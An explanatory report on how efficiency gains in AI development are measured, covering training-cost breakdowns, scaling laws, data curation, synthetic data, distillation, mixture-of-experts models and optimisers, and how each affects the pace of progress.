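# Efficiency gains across AI development and their effect on the pace of progress

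## The stages of building an AI model, and how efficiency is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set through an automatic process called training. Training and running a model both require expensive computing on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI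 has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Developers therefore look for savings at every stage. They clean the training text, design new models, and write software that keeps the chips busier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), uses the term "software progress" for improvements in algorithms or data that lower the training compute needed for a given capability. By most estimates, it lowers that compute several-fold a year.

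### From first experiments to a running model

The most detailed public accounts of the resources each stage uses are about Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time. The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, almost certainly far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the proportions below are only a guide.

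Researchers start with experiments, training many small models to compare designs, settings and mixtures of text before committing to an expensive run. Developing *LinMix* (2026), a method for choosing how much of each kind of text a model should read, involved training about 7,000 tiny models, which took about 6,600 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Forty-four larger runs to check the results took about 25,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project, including evaluations and failed jobs, took about 51,000. Experiments also occupy the most expensive staff, but the Chinese developer MiniMax still spent more on research compute ($142 million) than on staff ($48 million) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

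Alongside this work, developers prepare the data. They gather text, largely from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how often each source should appear. They count text in tokens, fragments that are often a word or part of one. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. Developers now also use other models to generate some of the data. Generating and screening such material for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues count these hours separately because the AMD chips are much weaker than the Nvidia H100s used for training.

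In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in the data mix. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, first on 512 H100s and later on 1,024. Two short extensions followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, and the other on long documents.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts from the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that update the model were idle about 75% of the time while other chips generated the rollouts.

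Ettinger and colleagues put the full training sequence for this model at 56 days on 1,024 H100s, with about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This price excludes most of the work on the model family, for which Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, or nearly $17 million at the same rate. Development, which included experiments, failed runs and trial settings, accounted for 82% of those hours.

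| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs only | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data-mix tests | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Imitation of example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Learning from answer pairs | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% |

Commercial developers seem to divide their spending in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese developers. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They are also shares of dollars spent, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so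 final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the money.

The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model. It uses chips for as long as the model has users, and its cost grows with every token the model reads or writes.

### Counting the arithmetic

To compare runs on different chips, researchers count FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual shortcut:

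C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations in total. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another across the context, which is small when the model is wide and the context short. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

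Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, often written 6e24. The same calculation gives about 1.1e24 FLOP for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

The same training budget could buy a larger model trained on fewer tokens, or a smaller one trained on more. DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models to find the best split, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The rule of thumb from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter. For 6e24 FLOP it implies roughly 220 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens, so by this standard the model in the worked case is too small and trained on too many tokens. Developers often choose this on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points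 out, the rule minimises error only for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Inference needs just the prediction step, about 2N FLOP per token, so the worked model would use as much compute on inference as it did on training after processing 30 trillion tokens. A developer who expects more traffic than that has good reason to accept a slightly inefficient training run.

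### Loss, and the curves it follows

Pretraining has a natural measure of success, called the loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

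Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that pattern is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form, which in the symbols used here is

L = E + A·C^(-a)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve above E, and the exponent a sets how fast the curve falls. Subtracting E and taking logarithms of both sides gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, a straight line with slope −a. The line is known to hold only over the tested range, and its slope can differ between set-ups.

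The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a value of about 0.05, using a version of the law without a floor on the loss. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

### What a threefold gain means

An improvement in method shifts this curve, and the compute-equivalent gain expresses the shift as one number. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one with the improvement. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the improved model's performance.

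Suppose a new training method has a gain of 3. A model that needed 6e24 FLOP now reaches the same loss with 2e24, or the developer can still use 6e24 and get the model that the old method would have produced with 1.8e25. The 1.8e25 FLOP is the effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a chosen reference method. These two descriptions of the same improvement give very different impressions. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a method that cuts the compute needed for a given loss by two thirds lowers the loss by only about 5% if the developer uses as much compute as before.

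In the simplest case, the gain is the same at every scale. A threefold gain, for example, changes the formula to L = E + A·(3C)^(-a), which shifts the line on the logarithmic plot sideways without changing its slope. Other improvements change the exponent, so the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has an exponent of 0.0625, and they perform equally well at 1e20 FLOP. The new method needs 1e24 FLOP to match the old one at 1e25, a tenfold gain. But the old method would need nearly 1.8e26 FLOP to match the new one at 1e25, an eighteenfold gain.

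Both kinds of movement occur in practice. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the standard design for language models, with one that lacked four later refinements, and found almost parallel lines. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Those slopes differed, so the gain grew with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Any statement of effective compute needs a reference method and, where slopes differ, a scale.

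The size of a gain also depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, improved instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests. The 3,900 figure is therefore not a general multiplier. Model size can also mislead. When a small new model matches a large old one, it may have been trained on many more tokens, in which case C = 6ND would show little or no saving in training compute.

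### FLOP, time, money and data

The best-known early measurement of such gains comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. That compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

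Their result is about FLOP, and a saving in FLOP need not bring an equal saving in anything else. The dollar cost also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that does useful model computation. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the hourly price. On chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the worked case of 6e24 FLOP takes 4.8 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and 11.2 million at 15%. At $2 an hour, the same computation costs $9.6 million at the higher utilisation and $22.5 million at the lower. A method that cuts FLOP threefold but halves utilisation therefore cuts the bill by only a third. Utilisation also varies between stages. Olmo 3's larger model ran at about 41% in pretraining, while *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small open model, gives figures well below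 10% for post-training.

Reducing wall-clock training time can increase the compute required. A developer can finish sooner by processing more tokens before each parameter update, because more chips can then work in parallel. Kaplan and colleagues describe how, past a certain batch size, this speedup requires more FLOP to reach the same loss. Data efficiency is a separate measure. Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer short of text may train a larger model on fewer tokens, using more compute per token.

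These measures can differ widely. GoogLeNet, one of the networks in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 11 times fewer passes over the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many FLOP, so the compute saving was only 4.3-fold. For the later and harder target of matching ResNet-50's accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in FLOP, while entrants in a public cost competition cut the price of a training run from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That fall in price reflects better algorithms, but also newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

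## Better training data, synthetic data and distillation

Training on a token of spam takes as much compute as training on a token from a textbook, according to the formula C = 6ND. If a developer replaces text from which the model learns little with text from which it learns more, the model reaches the same performance with fewer tokens and therefore less compute.

### From web pages to a corpus

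Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To build the web part of Olmo 3's corpus, Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents.

The first step is extraction, which separates the readable text of a page from its code, menus and advertisements so that the model doesn't use compute learning to predict page clutter. *AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus extracted with the help of a language model, cites an earlier project that gained more than 2.5 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by using better extractors than the one that produces Common Crawl's ready-made text files. The choice of extractor also affects how much text remains after filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three common extractors and found that 61% of the pages that passed filtering did so with only one of them.

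The Olmo team next used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact copies. Removing them left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header, left 9.8 billion. The team then cut long passages that recurred across pages, which removed another 14% of the text. A model learns much less from the tenth copy of a page than from the first, so deduplication saves most of the compute that the copies would have used. It also lets developers choose what to repeat.

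A small, fast classifier then scores what remains. The Olmo team trained theirs to tell question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from ordinary web pages, and sorted the corpus by score and topic into 480 groups. To set the proportions, the team trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. In tests on models with 1 billion parameters, this mixture lowered the average loss on 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte of text, though performance got worse on 13 of them. Within a topic, the team repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example from the report, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are left out.

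*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) measured how much compute data selection saves, using over 500 models trained with budgets from 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP. Choosing pages that resembled benchmark questions cut the compute needed for a given score 4.7-fold compared with a lightly filtered crawl, and 2.1-fold compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong public corpus. The ratio of these figures implies that DCLM's own filter cut compute about 2.2-fold. The researchers kept the test questions out of the selection, but they chose pages to suit the ten benchmarks on which they scored the models. When they used other benchmarks to choose the pages, the results still matched or beat DCLM-Baseline.

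*Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that held compute fixed, with 8-billion-parameter models each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with Nvidia's own corpus.

Data selection seems to matter less as models grow. In the Apple experiments, the best filter kept the top 3% of the crawl at 1e20 FLOP and the top 30% at 1e23 FLOP. A small run trains on little text, so it should use only the best, but a large run exhausts the best text and gains more from variety.

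### Data against model design

An experiment published in 2026 aimed to measure the gains from data and from model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one public model recipe (the architecture, the optimiser that updates the parameters, and the training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained models with old recipes on new corpora and with new recipes on old corpora, using compute budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. All models used the same tokeniser and context length, and the researchers searched for the best split between parameters and tokens for each combination.

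The researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and calculated compute-equivalent gains from the scores. They could not compare the models by loss because the corpora differed, and any test text would have favoured the corpus closest to it.

At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold per year), and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold per year). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

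The combined gain is smaller than the product of these two gains. The researchers also measured the joint improvement, from the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus to the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus, and found a factor of 1.57 a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years that compounds to about a 15-fold reduction in compute (1.57^6), roughly a third of the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the separate gains would give (12.0 × 3.7).

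The researchers nevertheless call the two kinds of gain mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16e18 FLOP and found that fixed effects for recipe and corpus, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores. But gains in test scores can add up even when compute savings don't multiply, because a one-point gain takes more compute in some parts of the range than in others. Noise may also explain some of the gap, since the grid had only one run per combination and some of the multipliers relied on extrapolation. I5 is the better estimate of total progress in this experiment.

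The figure also comes from very small models. The largest training run used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's larger model. At that size, data selection probably looks more important than it is for leading models, for the reason the Apple results suggest. Model design probably looks less important, because many design improvements keep large runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long contexts, which matters little in tiny runs. The tests were easy, and harder ones in coding or mathematics might have favored different data. The researchers tuned few training settings besides the learning rate, and choosing a different corpus or recipe for each year would have changed the figures. They also left out synthetic data, which developers now use on a large scale.

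Before this experiment, one practitioner had argued that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress, and had proposed much the same test. Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and algorithms, and credit algorithms with whatever compute does not explain, so gains from better data are counted as algorithmic. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The practitioner attributes this to Qwen3's larger corpus, which includes a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and model answers, and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Two of the main suppliers each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

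This argument rests more on experience than on measurement, and the Qwen3 comparison does not hold compute fixed, since training on a larger corpus takes more compute. The gains may also overstate progress in general ability, because scores will rise faster than ability if developers choose text to match the benchmarks. The practitioner suspects that Llama 2 is still better at answering questions about obscure old forum posts, which nobody tests.

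Some people have cited the paper by Gundlach and colleagues in support of this view. It attributes a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in algorithms, which leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained out of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for all progress over the period. One of the paper's co-authors has replied that the paper does not claim that data fills this gap, let alone that data explains the growth in capabilities. Its measure is loss, which has no simple relation to performance on tasks and misses many important innovations. The paper also can't put an upper limit on the role of data, because better training data may raise test scores a lot while only slightly reducing the loss on a fixed text.

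### Text written by models

Developers can also use a language model to rewrite the text they have, turning a web page into something more instructive, such as a tutorial or a worked problem. They then train on a mix of rewritten and ordinary text. The facts mostly come from the original page, but the new version states them more clearly and in a form closer to the questions users ask.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of rewriting text for pretraining. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaged the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on ordinary text from DCLM gave a score of 13.77. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems raised this to 15.31, as tables to 14.83, and as lists of questions and answers to 14.45. Plainer rewrites, in the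 style of Wikipedia or as summaries, gave lower scores than the ordinary DCLM text.

For most prompts, generating synthetic data did not require a large model. A model with 1 billion parameters produced better mathematics problems than one with 27 billion from the same family. Variety in the output mattered more than tidiness. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 sampled outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, often left its solutions unfinished but still produced better training data than Qwen 3.

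The gains were uneven, however. Models trained on the table format did much better at reading comprehension but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues note that some of the improvement may come from practice with the format of the tests. Dropping the original web text lowered the scores for all four of their new formats.

A larger study at Meta, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and reached a similar conclusion about mixing. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering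 would probably have produced some of the same speedup.

Rewritten text can lose its advantage when the comparison is with cleaner web text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a test that compared three datasets late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model received 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text, of question-and-answer rewrites of similar pages, or of both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively.

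The speedups also leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters, which needs about 14 billion FLOP per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP per token. If a third of the tokens are synthetic and the model trains on each of them once, generating them adds nearly 80% to the training compute and reduces a fivefold saving to less than threefold. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same text would add less than 1%.

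Developers now generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes 2.1 trillion new tokens made by rewriting web pages of medium-high quality with one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. The computing time required depends mostly on the model that generates the text. Niklaus and colleagues produced about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while an earlier project produced about 1.1 million with a 70-billion-parameter model. At those rates, 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 GPU-hours with the smaller model and more than 7 million with the larger one. By comparison, the final pretraining runs for Olmo 3 took about 1.3 million GPU-hours.

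### Distillation and the teacher's bill

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In one form, the student trains on text that a stronger model wrote. In the other, it learns directly from the teacher's probabilities.

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and continues with "cup". A teacher reading the same words gives most of the probability to "cup", some to "mug" and "glass", and almost none to "Tuesday". The student adjusts its parameters to match all of these probabilities, so it learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to piece together from many. In symbols, the student minimises

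−Σ p(a)·log q(a)

at each position, where the sum runs over every possible token a, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

The idea is old by the standards of the field. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT, popularised it for language models in 2019. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list Google's Gemma and Gemini and Apple's own models among the recent families that have benefited. They also ran the most careful public test of whether distillation saves compute, using students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The answer depends on who pays for the teacher. With the usual approximations, their formula for the total is

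C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, which has N_S parameters, on D_S tokens. The second is the compute the teacher uses to predict those same tokens, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. Published figures for a small model's training compute usually include only the first term.

In this example, the teacher is the model from the previous section, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The student has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 4 trillion tokens.

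| What the total includes | FLOP | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.9e23 | 1 |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 9.9e23 | 5 |
| Plus the teacher's training, but not its predictions | 6.2e24 | 32 |
| Everything | 7.0e24 | 36 |

Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation works better than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training matches it. When they counted the teacher's training and had only one student to produce, ordinary training was always better. A stronger teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and ended up with a higher loss.

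So distillation is worthwhile when a company needs the teacher anyway, either to sell or to train many students, as a leading developer with models in several sizes normally does. But anyone who judges progress by the training compute of small models will credit better methods with a gain that partly came from the teacher's compute. The same error arises when the teacher belongs to someone else. The Italian model *EngGPT2* learned partly from examples that Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, but its own training compute doesn't include any of the compute used for those models. Developers who follow the leaders can save a lot of compute by using other companies' models as teachers.

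### Whether the text runs out

Curation can only select from text that already exists. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that compute keeps growing exponentially while the supply of high-quality text stays finite. The Common Crawl pool behind DCLM contains 240 trillion tokens, but DCLM-Baseline keeps only 3.8 trillion of them. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens.

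Developers could filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from the crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the data. Even documents with their words in random order helped, presumably because related words still appeared together. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole crawl would beat a standard filtered version at around 1e30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. That is a long extrapolation, but it agrees with the Apple finding that the best filter becomes less strict with scale.

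Another option is to read the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much fresh text a model would need to get the same benefit. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to a half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, with repeats included. This comes to between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. By then, the corpus has done the work of roughly three to six times as much fresh text.

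The benefit of repeating text eventually runs out. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, the fitted formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, after which extra compute makes the model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports overfitting, in which models fit their training text more closely but get worse on new text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), developers can go well past the usual point of overfitting by combining several models and using strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that the best results can require too many sequential training steps to meet a deadline, however many chips are available. These experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters. The methods also save text by using more compute, so they help developers with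 large budgets but don't make training cheaper.

Rewriting also extends the supply, and it can use text that filters would discard. Niklaus and colleagues took the pages that a classifier rated lowest, rewrote them as tutorials and mixed them half and half with the highest-rated pages. The mixture scored 12.99, against 11.82 for the best pages alone and 8.83 for the worst pages in their original form. Developers combine rewriting with the other methods. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training data that repeated the best web pages and the synthetic text several times and left out the medium-quality pages.

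It is much less certain how far rewriting can stretch a corpus of many trillions of tokens. The models in the test of low-rated pages were trained on only 21 billion tokens, and there was enough good text to supply them. Kang and colleagues trained models on up to 200 billion tokens and saw no sign that rewritten text degraded them, but their fitted curves suggest that a high share of it works less well for larger models than for smaller ones. Neither study settles whether a developer short of text would do better to rewrite a good page five times or to train on the original five times.

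## Pretraining algorithms, and why some gains grow with scale

Besides improving the data, developers can get more out of each FLOP by changing the model itself or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Some of these changes save more compute as training runs get larger. This complicates the history of AI progress, since an old invention can go on producing measured gains for years just because developers keep using more compute.

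### Mixture of experts

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

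A small component, the router, picks the experts for each token. It scores each expert by how closely the list of numbers that represents the token matches a learned list for that expert. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also have shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common patterns.

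Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses only 104 billion, because it passes through just 16 of 896 routed experts. The N in C = 6ND counts active parameters, so training on a token takes about a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. The compute-equivalent gain is much smaller than 27, because the fair comparison is with a dense model that performs as well as K3, and one with 2.8 trillion parameters would presumably perform better.

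*Towards Greater Leverage* (Ant Group, 2025) compares a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, which makes the efficiency gain about sevenfold.

Other estimates range widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a gain of at most 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites the Ant Group estimate as a gain of 7 at 1e22 FLOP and another paper's estimate as a gain of 20 at 1e20 FLOP. These two figures are hard to reconcile because the larger gain is at a hundredth of the compute, but both papers found that the gain over dense models keeps growing with scale.

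All of these figures count FLOP, so they don't reflect that a mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a dense model. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Early designs added a penalty for uneven loads to the loss, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek mostly relies on a small adjustment to each expert's score, which goes down when the expert has too many tokens and up when it has too few. The adjustment affects which experts receive a token but not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps a slight penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. In its first few layers, a fixed formula based on the token's ID replaces the learned router.

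The experts also take up far more memory than one chip has. K3's parameters alone fill about 5.56 terabytes at 16-bit precision, according to a Chinese explainer on its training, 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. That would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and other working data. The experts are therefore spread across many chips, and in every layer each token's list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. If the list has 7,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, sending it to 16 experts and back moves about 450 kilobytes per layer. Chips waiting for data do no arithmetic, so utilisation drops. DeepSeek used to limit how many machines a token could be sent to, but for V4 it removed the limit and redesigned how work is divided among chips to keep training efficient.

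### Muon against AdamW

At each training step, the model's errors on a batch of text yield a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimiser turns the gradient into an update to the parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, computes the update for each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still change at a useful rate. Muon, a newer optimiser, computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together.

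A two-by-two matrix shows the difference between AdamW and Muon. Suppose the gradient has 5.05 and 4.95 in its first row, and 4.95 and 5.05 in its second. This is the sum of a strong pattern, in which all four entries have the same sign, and a pattern a hundred times weaker, in which the diagonal entries are positive and the other two are negative. AdamW's first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry. Since all four are positive, every entry in the update is the same size and the weak pattern disappears. Muon gives the two patterns equal strength, so its update has 1 and 0 in the first row, and 0 and 1 in the second.

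For a general gradient matrix G, the decomposition is

G = UΣVᵀ

where Σ lists the strengths of the patterns, and Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, with all the strengths set to 1. A short series of matrix multiplications gets close enough, at little extra cost when each batch contains millions of tokens. One proposed explanation for Muon's success is that weak patterns carry information about rarer features of the text, which a model would otherwise learn slowly.

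Moonshot, which used a version of Muon for K3's predecessor K2, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a gain of about 1.9 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the gain from Muon and similar optimisers was about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

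New methods often look good because the old method was poorly tuned, so the twofold figure is not settled.

The comparison stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens in models a hundred times larger. Developers use Muon at that size, which suggests they still see some benefit. Muon can also disturb other parts of a model, as the title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) indicates.

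### The Chinchilla correction

Another large saving came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text, which required no new method. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. DeepMind's 2022 experiments, which produced the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and a model called Chinchilla, showed that this advice was wrong. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's test models, a parameter count that left out the embedding tables (which turn tokens into numbers), and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

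DeepMind's fitted formula shows what the old advice cost:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss is the sum of a floor of 1.69, a penalty for having too few parameters, and a penalty for having too little text. With 1e22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on only 40 billion tokens. The penalties are 0.10 for parameters and 0.44 for text, a total of 0.54. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 183 billion tokens. The penalties are then 0.17 and 0.29, a total of 0.46.

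Gundlach and colleagues derived the compute-equivalent gain from this formula. Their expression gives the following values.

| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 1e19 | 1.0 |
| 1e20 | 1.2 |
| 1e22 | 3.4 |
| 1e23 | 7.3 |
| 1e24 | 18 |

The mistake had almost no effect at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, which helps explain why it took two years to find. The gains from correcting it are calculated from a fitted curve, on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice. For many models of the period, nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

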